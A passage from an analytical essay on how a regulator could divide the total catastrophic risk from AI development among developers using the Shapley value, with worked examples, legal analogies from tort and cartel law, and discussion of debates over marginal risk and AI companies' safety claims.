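### The scale of measurement

The effect on B and C also depends on the scale. An authority could measure risk as −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe. Independent developers' chances of avoiding a catastrophe multiply, and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so their risks add up on this scale. A's 30% becomes 0.357, B's 20% becomes 0.223 and C's 10% becomes 0.105. The total is 0.685, which corresponds to the combined risk of 49.6%.

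Each developer now adds the same amount to whichever coalition it joins. Its standalone, last-in and Shapley charges are therefore equal, and A's cut does not change the charges of B and C. Each developer's share of the total is almost the same as when the authority divides the probability itself. A's share rises from 51.8% to 52.1%, while B's falls from 32.7% to 32.6% and C's from 15.5% to 15.4%.

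The choice of scale matters more when the risks are larger. If one developer had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and another had a 50% chance, the first would bear 71% of the total on the probability scale and 77% on the logarithmic one. For risks of around 1%, the two scales give almost identical shares.

For disasters that can recur, the logarithmic scale gives the average number to expect if they happen at a steady rate. It suits a permanent loss of control less well, since that can happen only once. It also doesn't remove the overlap between developers whose models are substitutes. If the authority converts the shares back into percentage points of the total risk, B's charge again rises from 16.2 to 18.1 when A makes its cut.

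### Probability, expected deaths and worst outcomes

A much bigger choice is which quantity to divide. Suppose developer D has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, and developer E independently has a 0.1% chance of causing one that kills a billion. If the deaths from the two catastrophes add up, the Shapley shares are:

| Quantity divided | Total | D's share | E's share |
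|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one catastrophe | 1.1% | 91% | 9% |
| Expected deaths | 1.1 million | 9% | 91% |
| Average deaths in the worst 0.1% of outcomes | About 1 billion | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The charges sum exactly to the total whether risk is measured as the probability of catastrophe, expected deaths, or the average over the worst outcomes, which banks call expected shortfall. Probability is the natural choice if the authority's limit is a probability and the catastrophes are about equally bad. Expected deaths account for severity, but they require an estimate of how many people each catastrophe would kill, and the most extreme scenarios can dominate the result. Expected shortfall makes the charges depend almost entirely on those scenarios.

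Value at risk, another measure that banks use, is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. At the 99.9% level, it is the smallest loss that has at most a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. A developer with a 0.06% chance of causing a catastrophe has a value at risk of zero. Two such developers, acting independently, have a combined chance of about 0.12%, so their joint value at risk is the full loss. Value at risk is therefore supermodular here, even though the probabilities are slightly submodular, and the last-in charges sum to twice the total.

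When risk is measured by the worst outcomes, the authority must also choose whether to work out those outcomes afresh for each coalition or always use the full system's. In *Allocating Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions*, Tarashev and colleagues compare the two methods for five large and five small banks, using value at risk. When bank failures were less correlated, the system's value at risk matched the failure of two large banks, so the fixed-outcome method assigned 100% of the risk to the large banks. When failures were more correlated, the value at risk matched the failure of four small banks, and the method assigned 100% to the small ones. Working out the worst outcomes afresh gave the large banks 66% of the risk at the lower correlation and 72% at the higher.

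Both methods apply the Shapley value, and the charges sum to the total risk under each. Tarashev and colleagues recommend fresh outcomes for measuring what a bank contributes to the risk, and fixed outcomes for pricing insurance against a crisis.

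## Null players and developers who reduce risk

A null player adds no risk to any coalition. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, write this as v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S that doesn't contain player i. With ten developers, each can join 512 coalitions, counting the empty one, and a null player adds zero risk to all of them. The last-in charge depends only on the risk a developer adds to one of these, the coalition of the other nine.

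Null players can still behave badly. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a standard legal example in which three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the top of a mountain. One person leaning on the car wouldn't move it, but any two would send it over the edge. Ferey and Dehez add a fourth person, who is speeding on a highway far away. This driver is negligent but is a null player, because the speeding makes no difference to the car regardless of who is leaning on it. The other three are each responsible for a third of the damage.

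### The replaceability argument

A developer might argue that it owes nothing because the risk would exist without it:

1. If this developer left and all the others stayed, the total risk would be the same.
2. So this developer adds nothing to the risk.
3. A developer that adds nothing to the risk owes nothing.
4. So this developer owes nothing.

The opening premise can be true, as it is for A and B in the earlier example, where an attacker needs only one of their two interchangeable models. But it establishes only that the developer's last-in charge is zero. Under the null player axiom, a developer owes nothing if it adds nothing to any coalition. A adds 6 percentage points to the empty coalition, so the axiom doesn't cover it. The argument seems to work because "adds nothing" changes meaning between the second step and the third.

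Ferey and Dehez make the same point about the car. Each person's push was unnecessary, but only because the other two pushes were enough. This excuse applies to all three people, just as it did to the five asbestos mines.

A developer could make the argument work by claiming that it owes only what its departure would prevent. This is coherent, but it replaces the Shapley value with the last-in charge and gives up the efficiency axiom, so it needs its own defence. "The risk would exist without me" can also mean that a new company would take the developer's place. In that case the claim is about what to assume when defining v, and the assessor has to settle it before applying any axiom.

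### Four developers put to the test

In each row of this table, developer X works alongside developer A, and the total risk is 6%. Contributions and charges are in percentage points.

| Developer X | Risk from A alone | Risk from X alone | X adds to the empty coalition | X adds to A | X's Shapley charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot contribute to the harm | 6% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies A's model exactly after A publishes it | 6% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
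| Creates risk only together with A | 0% | 0% | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Is redundant today | 6% | 6% | 6 | 0 | 3 |

If the harm is an engineered pathogen, a company that makes only weather forecasts plausibly cannot contribute to it. The company is a null player for that risk only, and could still be assigned a share of the risk from a different pathway to catastrophe.

The copyist is also a null player. It has nothing to copy without A, and if A is present, attackers already have the original. The replaceability argument reaches the right conclusion here, and A is charged the full 6 points. The copyist's dependence on A is reflected in v, which is zero for the copyist alone. It doesn't come from averaging over orders, since the copyist adds nothing even in the hypothetical order where it arrives first. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) treats harms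 that happen in succession as a separate class, "sequential liability games".

Few real copyists would be null players. If X removed the safeguards from its copy of A's model and so raised the total risk to 8%, X would add 2 points to A's risk. X's charge would be 1 point and A's would be 7. The zero charge for an unmodified copy also assumes that "without A" means A never published its model. If it means that A withdraws the model today, X's copy is still available, so X is redundant and its charge is 3 points.

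A developer that creates risk only together with A can truthfully say that its system is harmless by itself. This shows that its standalone charge is zero, but neither a standalone charge of zero nor a last-in charge of zero proves that a developer is a null player.

With three or more developers, one that would cause no harm alone, and whose removal would prevent none, may still not be a null player. Ferey and Dehez describe three firms that pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where anything above 75 units kills the fish. Firm 1 pours 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour 30 each. Firm 2's 30 units wouldn't kill the fish alone, and removing them wouldn't save the fish, because the other two firms' 80 units are still lethal. But if only firm 1 were polluting, adding firm 2 would raise the total from 50 to 80 units and kill the fish, so firm 2 is not a null player. The Shapley shares are two thirds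 for firm 1 and a sixth each for firms 2 and 3.

The redundant developer's charge can change even if it does nothing. If A installs safeguards that eliminate its own risk, X's last-in charge rises from zero to 6 points and its Shapley charge from 3 to 6. The weather company's charge would stay at zero whatever A did.

### Should null players pay nothing?

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues object that the null player axiom carries moral assumptions. When people divide a benefit, the axiom requires that those who produced nothing get nothing, so it could justify excluding unemployed people from social security. The researchers propose a weaker condition, under which adding a game in which a player is null may change that player's allocation, but the change may depend only on the total being added, not on how other players produce it.

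If this condition replaces the null player axiom and additivity is slightly strengthened, the possible rules are exactly the mixes of the Shapley value and an equal split in a fixed proportion. For example, suppose A and B are interchangeable, the weather company is the third developer, and the total risk is 6%. A rule that gives the equal split a weight of one quarter attributes 2.75 percentage points each to A and B, and 0.5 to the weather company.

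The objection has less force for charges than for benefits, because need is a reason to give someone a share of a benefit they didn't produce, but not to hold a company responsible for a risk it didn't create. A flat levy on every developer might still be a sensible way to fund a regulator, but it wouldn't measure each developer's part in the risk.

### Credits for lowering the risk

Some developers may make others safer. Suppose A alone creates a 6% risk, and developer G creates none but publishes a method that A uses to cut its risk to 4%. G adds nothing to the empty coalition and −2 points to A, so its Shapley charge is −1 point, which is a credit.

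The efficiency axiom requires the charges to sum to the total risk of 4%, so this credit raises A's charge above that total. A adds 6 points to the empty coalition and 4 points when it joins G, so its charge is the average, 5 points. Without G its charge would be 6 points, although A might still find it absurd to answer for more risk than exists. The two developers split the 2-point reduction equally, which seems fair if the reduction needed both G's method and A's willingness to use it.

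Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, give a stranger example. A doctor negligently prescribes a drug that would kill the patient. A nurse negligently forgets to give it, which saves the patient's life, but the patient goes untreated and suffers a setback. They value the loss of life at 10 and the setback at 1:

| Who is negligent | Loss |
|---|---|
| Doctor only | 10 |
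| Nurse only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The doctor's negligence adds 10 if the nurse is careful and nothing if the nurse is negligent, so the doctor's share is 5. The nurse's negligence adds 1 if the doctor is careful and −9 if the doctor is negligent, so the nurse's share is −4. The shares sum to the actual loss of 1.

Few people would want to reward the nurse for forgetting. The nurse's credit is large only because the doctor's mistake was deadly, and G's credit likewise depends on how dangerous A is. If A's risk were 12% and G's method again removed a third of it, G's credit would double to 2 points.

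Lando and Schweizer assume that liability can't be negative, which sets a floor at zero. The doctor is then charged 5 and the nurse zero, for a total of five times the loss. A floor can only raise charges, so whenever it applies, the charges add up to more than the loss. In working through the example, they also cap total liability at the loss, so the doctor pays 1 and the nurse pays nothing.

This restores the sum, but the charges are no longer Shapley charges. If an authority did the same with A and G, A's charge would be 4 points and G's would be zero. A, the company that created the risk, would get the whole benefit of G's method.

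An authority that sets a floor must also decide whether a developer's reductions in one pathway can offset its charges in another. Suppose a developer's charge is 3 points for pathogens and −2 for cyberattacks, because its tools help defenders. Without a floor, its total charge is 1 point, whether the authority adds up the pathways before or after dividing the risk among developers. The total is 3 points if the floor applies to each pathway and 1 point if it applies only to the sum.

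Courts face a similar choice. According to Lando and Schweizer, American courts mainly subtract a benefit from damages when it concerns the same interest as the harm, which resembles a floor on each pathway. In the doctor and nurse example, Lando and Schweizer also apply a legal test that ignores offsetting benefits, and it reverses the result. Liability under this test depends on who contributed to the setback, the injury the patient actually suffered, so the nurse is liable for all of it and the doctor for none.

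A developer who lowers the risk in one coalition doesn't necessarily receive a credit. In another version of the car example from Ferey and Dehez, one person pushes with a force of 5, another pushes with 20, and a third pulls the opposite way with 15. A net force of 10 in either direction destroys the car. Either of the two stronger people would destroy it alone, but together they exert a net force of only 5, and the car survives. Adding the weak push raises the net force to 10 and destroys it. Each of the stronger people therefore makes a negative contribution when joining the other alone, but averaged over all six orders, each of the three people has a share of one third of the damage.

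### The claim that a careful developer improves the odds

Some AI companies defend their work by claiming that their presence makes the world safer, which is a stronger claim than replaceability. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a critical LessWrong post, summarizes the reasoning of AI companies' leaders: they can't stop AI development, but they can "race more safely than the competition".

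A developer that is safer than its competitors can still increase the total risk. For example, a developer with a separate 2% risk adds to the total if its competitors' risks stay at 6% each. To lower the total, it has to displace competitors or change what they do.

A careful developer could reduce total risk by displacing a riskier one. Suppose developer A alone would create a 6% risk and a careful developer G alone would create a 2% risk. If both are racing, each is equally likely to build the decisive system first, and only the winner's system matters, then the total risk is 4%. G adds 2 percentage points of risk when it joins the empty coalition and subtracts 2 when it joins A. These contributions average to a Shapley charge of zero, but G is not a null player because neither contribution is zero. G would earn a credit only if its risk alone were less than a third of A's.

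Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company could, through its influence, make the overall risk from AI lower than if it didn't exist. Other companies could adopt its published safety methods, competition for staff would push them to match its practices, and its public analyses of risk would improve oversight. Amodei says explicitly that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

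Anthropic makes a related claim when it argues against pausing alone. According to its safety policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, a pause by careful companies alone would let the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the companies that paused would be less able to study safety. Pausing is different from never having existed, but both claims are about removing one company while the others continue. If these claims are right, the company's last-in charge is negative.

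A negative last-in charge doesn't make the Shapley charge negative. Suppose A and B each create a separate 6% risk, and at most one of the possible catastrophes can happen, so that the risks add up. G creates a 2% risk of its own, and its published methods cut A's risk and B's risk by 1.5 points each:

| G joins | Risk before | Risk after | G adds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 2% | 2 | 1/3 |
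| A | 6% | 6.5% | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| B | 6% | 6.5% | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| A and B | 12% | 11% | −1 | 1/3 |

G lowers total risk by one point on net, but its Shapley charge is still 0.5 points. G gets only half the credit for each reduction because the other half goes to the developer that used the method. In this example, G would earn a net credit only if it prevented more than twice the risk it creates.

A company that wanted a credit would therefore need evidence for every row. It would have to estimate the risk from its own systems if there were no competitors to influence. It would also need to know how much safer the company's methods make each competitor, and whether that competitor would have developed or adopted them anyway.

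The available evidence falls well short of this. GovAI reports that 11 other companies adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. That is reasonable evidence that the practice spread, but it doesn't show what those companies would have done without Anthropic or how much the frameworks reduced the risk.

A developer like G can also increase the risk from others. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field. If G's presence sped up A and B enough to add one point to each one's risk, G's last-in charge would rise from −1 to +1, and its Shapley charge from 0.5 to 1.5.

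Zarkesh (2026) raises a different danger in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, arguing that employees who believe their company is the one most likely to do good can more easily justify compromising on safety to keep it at the frontier. Zarkesh led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left partly because of lost confidence that the world was better off for the company's existence. This is one insider's judgement, not an estimate of any coalition's risk. But if it is right, G's own 2% would also rise, and that part of the risk counts in full in every row.

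## Redundant and substitutable developers

A developer is redundant if it adds risk to some smaller coalition but its departure alone would leave the total risk unchanged. The null player axiom assigns a zero share only to developers that add no risk to any coalition, so it doesn't determine the shares of redundant developers such as A and B.

### When any one developer is enough

Suppose any one of n ≥ 2 developers would create the whole risk R on its own. Then v(S) = R for every nonempty coalition S. If any developer leaves, the others still create R, so each developer's last-in charge is R − R = 0. The last-in charges therefore sum to zero, however large R is.

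Shapley's symmetry and efficiency axioms are enough to divide the risk. Each developer adds R to the empty coalition and nothing to any other coalition, so symmetry requires equal shares. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to R, so each is R/n. The proof doesn't use additivity, so anyone who accepts symmetry and efficiency must accept the result, even if they doubt additivity. Averaging over orders gives the same answer, because the first developer to arrive adds all of R, and each developer comes first in 1/n of the orders.

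Sempere illustrates the result with Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact. The Shapley value gives each man half the credit.

Another of Sempere's examples, from 2019, concerns GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that some people then thought dangerous. Ten people each reproduce the model and release it freely, and the first release does all the damage, a hypothetical loss of 10 million units of utility. If any one of them had not released it, the other nine would still have caused the damage, so everyone's last-in charge is zero. Each person's Shapley charge is 1 million units. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini recalls arguing at the time that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable, and concludes that GPT-2 harmed nobody but that people were right to worry about later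 models.

An uncomfortable consequence of equal division is that each person's share falls as more people release the model. If an eleventh person released it, the first ten would each be responsible for about 909,000 units, although none of them had behaved any better.

### How small is one developer's marginal risk?

The equal split helps settle a 2026 argument about marginal risk on the forum LessWrong. In a polemic against marginal risk, David Scott Krueger argued that there are only three to ten frontier AI developers, depending on how one counts, so one developer's marginal risk should still be between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total is an unacceptable risk of human extinction, dividing it by three or ten probably won't make it acceptable.

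A reader replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. Each has a 10% chance of having aligned its system by the time it is built, meaning that the system's goals are safe enough that it won't kill everyone. The developers are about equally likely to finish first, and the first system determines the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent misaligned rivals from being built later.

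The chance that at least one developer succeeds in building such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The first system is misaligned in 90% of those cases, so the total risk is 89.28%. The same calculation gives 86.4% for two developers and 72% for one:

| Developers already present | Risk before | Risk after | Points added by the next developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 72 |
| One | 72% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
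| Two | 86.4% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The standalone charge is 72 points and the last-in charge is 2.88. A developer is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, so its Shapley charge is the average of the last column, 29.76 points.

The reader was right that the last-in charge of 2.88 is far below a third of the 89.28 total; it is one thirty-first. But the Shapley charge is 29.76, exactly a third, because identical developers always split the total equally. Krueger's estimate was therefore a good measure of one developer's share, though a poor measure of how much its departure would reduce the risk. As the reader observed, most of the risk comes with the first developer. Any of the three could be first, so the low last-in charge doesn't make each of them a minor participant.

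Krueger conceded that the estimate had been too naive, partly because several developers can overdetermine a catastrophe, meaning that more of them fail than are needed to cause it. Krueger added that this matters less when the risks are small. For example, if each of three developers had a 1% chance of building the dangerous system, the total risk would be 2.67%. A third of that is 0.89 percentage points, close to the last-in charge of 0.88.

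Krueger's main analogy also involves small risks. In it, a biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic can't excuse itself by pointing to a second, equally careless laboratory. This is true, but the laboratory would have no excuse under last-in reasoning either. If the two risks are independent, the second laboratory lowers the first one's last-in charge only from 1 percentage point to 0.99.

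Developers can also be redundant because their risks are correlated. They use similar technology, so they share some of the uncertainty about whether it is safe. Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 27.1%, and each developer's last-in charge is 8.1 percentage points and its Shapley charge about 9. If one unknown fact about the technology determines whether all three fail or none does, the total risk is 10%, and each developer's last-in charge is zero and its Shapley charge about 3.3 points. Correlation can therefore make developers fully redundant even when each one's risk is small and no attacker is choosing between their products. If only the developers' success at alignment were correlated, it wouldn't matter in the reader's example, because only the first system's alignment counts there.

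Krueger also pointed out that more developers mean more competition, which may encourage risk-taking. This effect makes developers less redundant. If adding a third developer in the reader's example cut everyone's chance of alignment from 10% to 5%, the total risk would be 94.24%. The last-in charge would rise from 2.88 points to 7.84, while the Shapley charge would rise only to 31.4.

### Partial substitutes

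Most competing models are imperfect substitutes. Suppose developers A and B would each create a 4% risk alone and a 5% risk together. This could happen if 3 percentage points of the risk come from attackers who could use either model, 1 point from attackers who could use only A's, and 1 point from attackers who could use only B's.

The last-in charges are 1 point each and leave out the 3 shared points, while the standalone charges are 4 points each and count them twice. Each developer's Shapley charge is 2.5 points, which is its own point plus half of the shared 3.

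The same method works for any number of developers if no attack needs more than one model. The authority lists the possible attacks, identifies the developers whose models would be enough for each one, and divides that attack's risk equally among them. By the additivity axiom, a developer's Shapley charge is the sum of its shares.

One developer can be redundant while the other isn't. If nobody depended on B's model alone, B would create a 3% risk by itself, and the total risk with both developers would be 4%. The risk would stay at 4% if B left but fall to 3% if A left. Their Shapley shares would be 2.5 percentage points for A and 1.5 for B.

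Sempere describes a similar case in charity. The Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets. If it had spent nothing, the British aid department would have bought $500,000 worth of nets with money it has no other use for. The foundation's counterfactual impact is $500,000 and the department's is zero, while their Shapley values are $750,000 and $250,000. The department gets credit for nets it never bought. Whether an AI company should be held responsible for a model it hasn't released therefore depends on what the assessor assumes about potential entrants.

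Shapley charges are also less sensitive than last-in charges to mistakes about how much models overlap. If each developer would create a risk of s alone and o of it is shared, the last-in charge is s − o and the Shapley charge is s − o/2. Suppose the assessor in the first example finds that only 2 points are shared, not 3. Each last-in charge rises from 1 point to 2, while each Shapley charge rises from 2.5 to 3. This lower sensitivity is a considerable advantage because competitors' models are hard to assess, as Williams and colleagues found.

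### One essential supplier and several substitutes

Some risks require one irreplaceable developer and any one of several interchangeable ones. Suppose only developer E's model can design a certain pathogen, while any of k other developers' models can guide the laboratory work. The risk exists only if E and at least one of the k substitutes are present.

E's share is the average fraction of the risk it adds when the k + 1 developers join in a random order. If E comes first, it adds nothing, because no substitute is there yet to help with the laboratory work. In any other position, it adds the whole risk. E comes first in one out of every k + 1 orders, so its share is k/(k + 1). When E comes first, the next developer adds the whole risk. The substitutes therefore have a combined share of 1/(k + 1), and by symmetry each has 1/(k(k + 1)).

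For a total risk of 6%, the charges in percentage points are:

| Number of substitutes | E's Shapley charge | Each substitute's Shapley charge | E's last-in charge | Each substitute's last-in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 5.25 | 0.11 | 6 | 0 |

The salmon pond is the case with two substitutes, where firm 1 is the essential supplier.

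Sempere applies the Shapley value to hiring, which has the same structure. An organisation can hire one of seven applicants, each of whom would produce 100 units of value in the post and would otherwise produce nothing. Sempere gives the organisation 85.71 units and each applicant 2.38, but these are the figures for six applicants. With seven, the organisation's share is 87.5 and each applicant's is about 1.79. Sempere also guesses that the organisation's share with n applicants is (n − 1)/n. The correct fraction is n/(n + 1), which agrees with Sempere's figures for one, two and three applicants.

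When a second substitute enters the market, the total risk remains 6%, but E's charge rises from 3 points to 4. The first substitute's charge falls from 3 points to 1, and the newcomer's is 1. E could object to the increase, but it reflects a real change in E's position. Before the newcomer arrived, either E or the only substitute could have ended the risk by leaving, whereas now only E can.

In a market, this kind of scarcity often lets a supplier earn a larger share of the profit. It is less clear that scarcity should also bring a larger share of the blame, particularly when the only change is that another careless company has joined the other stage. An authority could keep E's charge at 3 points by first dividing the risk equally between the two stages, but this would treat all the substitutes as one developer.

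### Overdetermined harm in law

Lawyers have long discussed the case of two careless people whose fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Under the but-for test, neither person caused the damage, because the house would have burned down even without that person's fire. Ferey and Dehez describe how legal authorities have avoided this result. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each person's negligence as a cause of the damage. So do the *Principles of European Tort Law*, which also contain a presumption of equal shares when several people probably contributed to the damage but none caused all of it or any identifiable part.

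Many legal scholars prefer a more general test, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, explain it with three walkers who lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger. Any two could have lifted it but one could not, so no walker was necessary or sufficient. However, the first and second walkers together were a sufficient set, and the first was necessary for that set to be sufficient. The first walker is therefore a cause of the rescue, and the same reasoning applies to the other two.

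In coalition terms, a developer passes the NESS test if some coalition would cause the harm with it but not without it. If adding developers never prevents the harm, the developers who fail the test are exactly the null players, and everyone who passes has a positive Shapley charge.

The NESS test can't determine how large that charge should be. Ferey and Dehez cite an asbestos example from the legal scholar Michael Green, in which a worker develops lung cancer once exposure reaches 100 units, and 21 companies each contribute 5 units. Each company fails the but-for test, because the other 20 contribute exactly 100 units, but passes the NESS test. Each has a Shapley share of 1/21.

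Green also asks what should happen if there are only two companies, one contributing 100 units and the other 5. The second company is now a null player, so its share is zero, although the same 5 units made a company responsible for a twenty-first of the illness in the earlier case. Dividing the harm by quantity would assign a twenty-first in both cases, but it would hold the second company responsible for an illness that its asbestos could not have affected.

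### Counting the ways of being necessary

Braham and van Hees use the NESS test to measure how much each person contributed to an event that has already happened. They count the sufficient sets in which a person's action was necessary and divide by the sum of everyone's counts. If three firms each dump enough poison to kill all the fish in a river, each firm's poison is necessary in only one set, the one that contains no other poison, so each firm's share is a third. The Shapley value also gives each firm a third.

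When participants differ, the answer depends on which sets count. Braham and van Hees describe a committee of five that approves a proposal if voter 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. One possible method counts only minimal sets, which contain nobody superfluous. Voter 1 belongs to one such set and each of the others belongs to three. Braham and van Hees reject this method because it gives the smallest share to the only person who could have passed the proposal alone. Their own index includes sets in which some members are superfluous:

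| Method | Voter 1 | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sets only | 7.7% | 23.1% |
| All sets in which the vote is necessary | 47.8% | 13.0% |
| Shapley value | 60% | 10% |

Braham and van Hees's index is a version of the Banzhaf index, rescaled so that the shares sum to one. They considered the Shapley value and rejected it because they saw no justification for the additivity axiom in this setting. They argue that combining two games creates a new causal structure, and that there is no reason to expect a person's contribution in it to equal the sum of their contributions in the old ones.

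This objection is reasonable when the axiom is applied to a single past event that either happened or didn't. It is weaker for a charge on future risk, where an authority needs to add up expected harm from different pathways. The objection also doesn't change the shares of developers who are perfect substitutes, since any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry gives them equal shares.

### Sufficient developers and necessary developers

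A more serious objection is that developers with very different power to stop a catastrophe can have the same Shapley charge. If A and B together create a 6% risk, each is charged 3 percentage points whether one developer is enough to create that risk or both are necessary. But a developer could end the risk by leaving only when both are necessary.

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, compare two committees of three, one that decides by majority and one that needs unanimity, and suppose that everyone votes yes. An earlier version of Braham and van Hees's index gives each voter a third of the responsibility in both committees. They object that the voters in the unanimous committee clearly bear more, because each of them could have prevented the decision. The objection applies equally to the Shapley value, which also gives each voter a third in both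 cases.

They propose an absolute measure, which doesn't have to sum to anything. It is the fraction of successful coalitions that would fail without the voter. In the majority committee, the successful coalitions are the three pairs and the full committee. A given voter is essential to two of these four, so the measure is one half. In the unanimous committee it is one. The results for A and B are:

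| Measure for each developer | Either developer is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone charge | 6 points | 0 points |
| Last-in charge | 0 points | 6 points |
| Shapley charge | 3 points | 3 points |
| Felsenthal and Machover's measure | 1/3 | 1 |

The Shapley value charges each developer the same amount whether either one is enough to create the risk or both are necessary, because it gives every order of arrival and its reverse the same weight. When either is enough, the risk appears with the first arrival, and when both are necessary, it appears with the last. Reversing the order turns the first arrival into the last.

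For any v, if an authority replaces the risk that each coalition would create by itself with the risk that the coalition's departure would prevent, each developer's standalone and last-in charges swap, but its Shapley charge stays the same.

Developers can also have the same share when their causal roles differ. In another of Ferey and Dehez's examples, a bridge collapses under 16 units of weight, and a train weighing 10 units is about to cross. One person has carelessly left 6 units on the bridge, and two others have left 3 units each. The 6-unit load is enough to make the bridge collapse under the train, but it isn't necessary, because the two 3-unit loads would together do the same. In the salmon pond example, firm 1's pollution is necessary but not enough on its own. Firm 1 and the person who left the 6-unit load both have a Shapley share of two thirds, and the other two parties in each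 example have one sixth each.

Not everyone shares Felsenthal and Machover's intuition. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, compares two cases in which two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot a victim at the same time. In the first, one bullet is enough to kill the victim. In the second, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit.

The assassins in the first case seem more responsible if causing a death means doing enough to kill, since each of them did, but those in the second seem more responsible if it means making the difference between life and death, since the victim would have lived if either had held back. Bernstein thinks there is no principled rule for choosing between these two ideas of causation. With two developers, the Shapley value reflects both ideas, because it assigns each developer the average of the risk it would create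 alone and the risk its departure would prevent.

The best reply to Felsenthal and Machover is that the charge measures a developer's involvement in the risk, not its control over the risk. Braham and van Hees defend this distinction. They reject the view that people are blameless for anything they couldn't have prevented, because it would excuse participants whose actions helped cause the harm. If either A or B alone is enough to create the risk, this view would excuse both.

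The Shapley value reflects control within a single risk, where it charges the essential supplier far more than any of the substitutes. It fails to reflect control only in comparisons between different risks, and some failure of this kind is unavoidable if the charges are to sum to the total. For example, two identical developers must each be charged half of a 6% risk, whether or not either could end it alone. Felsenthal and Machover accept that relative shares may be necessary when an authority has a fixed penalty to divide.

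An authority that wants to end the risk needs different information. If both developers are necessary for the risk, it can stop either one. If either is enough to create the risk, it has to stop both. It could learn this from the last-in charge for the two together, which is 6 points even though the charge for each alone is zero.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, go further and argue that causation doesn't come in degrees. They use their own paper as an example. One author might have had the idea without which it wouldn't exist, another might have worked the most hours, and a third might have written most of the words. Each fact matters for some purpose, such as deciding who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions, but none of them is the degree to which an author caused the paper.

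On this view, an authority shouldn't present a charge of 3 points as the amount A caused, but it can still use the number to divide a bill. Baron and colleagues suggest that responsibility can often be based on how much harm each person caused, as when one director of a bankrupt company lost it $1 million and another lost it $100,000. That method doesn't work for redundant developers, because no part of the 6% can be attributed to A but not to B.

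Courts can hold each party fully responsible for a loss and still divide the cost between them. Under joint and several liability, the owner of the burned house can recover the whole loss from either person who started a fire, and the one who pays can then claim a contribution from the other. Ferey and Dehez suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark for that second step. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to let either A or B cite the other's model as an excuse for exceeding a safety limit, and use the 3-point charges only to divide the cost between them.

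## Unequal fault and who counts as one developer

Under that division, A and B bear 3 points each even if A tested its model carefully and missed a dangerous flaw, while B found the same flaw and released its model anyway. The symmetry axiom requires equal charges for developers i and j whenever v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither of them, so care, profit and intent affect a developer's charge only if they change the risk.

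A developer that skips safeguards usually adds more risk to most coalitions, so its charge is higher without any adjustment for fault. The symmetry axiom is hard to accept only when two companies, such as a careful company A and a reckless company B, behave differently but happen to create the same risk. Ferey and Dehez quote Young as finding symmetry implausible when the parties differ in some other respect that bears on the division. B's recklessness plausibly bears on the division if an authority is charging the companies, but not if the authority only wants to know where the risk comes from.

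### Cartel damages and market shares

The same question arises in European competition law when companies illegally fix prices together. Under a 2014 directive, cartel members are jointly and severally liable to their customers, and a member that pays can recover money from the others according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused". The directive doesn't include a method for calculating that responsibility.

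*Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2021) proposes using the Shapley value to divide responsibility. It defines v(S) as the overcharge a customer would have paid if only the firms in S had fixed prices and the others had competed. In the model, each firm makes one product, and demand for that product falls when its price rises and grows when a rival's price rises. Cartel members choose prices that maximise their joint profit, while each outsider maximises its own.

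Suppose there are three identical firms with no production costs, and demand for each product responds twice as strongly to its own price as to both rivals' prices together. In suitable units, every price is 3.33 if the firms compete and 5 if all three collude, so full collusion overcharges firm 1's customers by 1.67. The overcharge would be 0.58 if firm 1 colluded with only one rival, and 0.14 if the two rivals colluded without it. Firm 1's Shapley share of the harm to its own customers is therefore 42%, and each rival's is 29%.

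These firms have the same size and costs but affect firm 1's customers differently, so the symmetry axiom doesn't require equal shares. Napel and Welter prove that with n identical firms, the seller's share lies between 1/n and one half and rises as the products become less alike.

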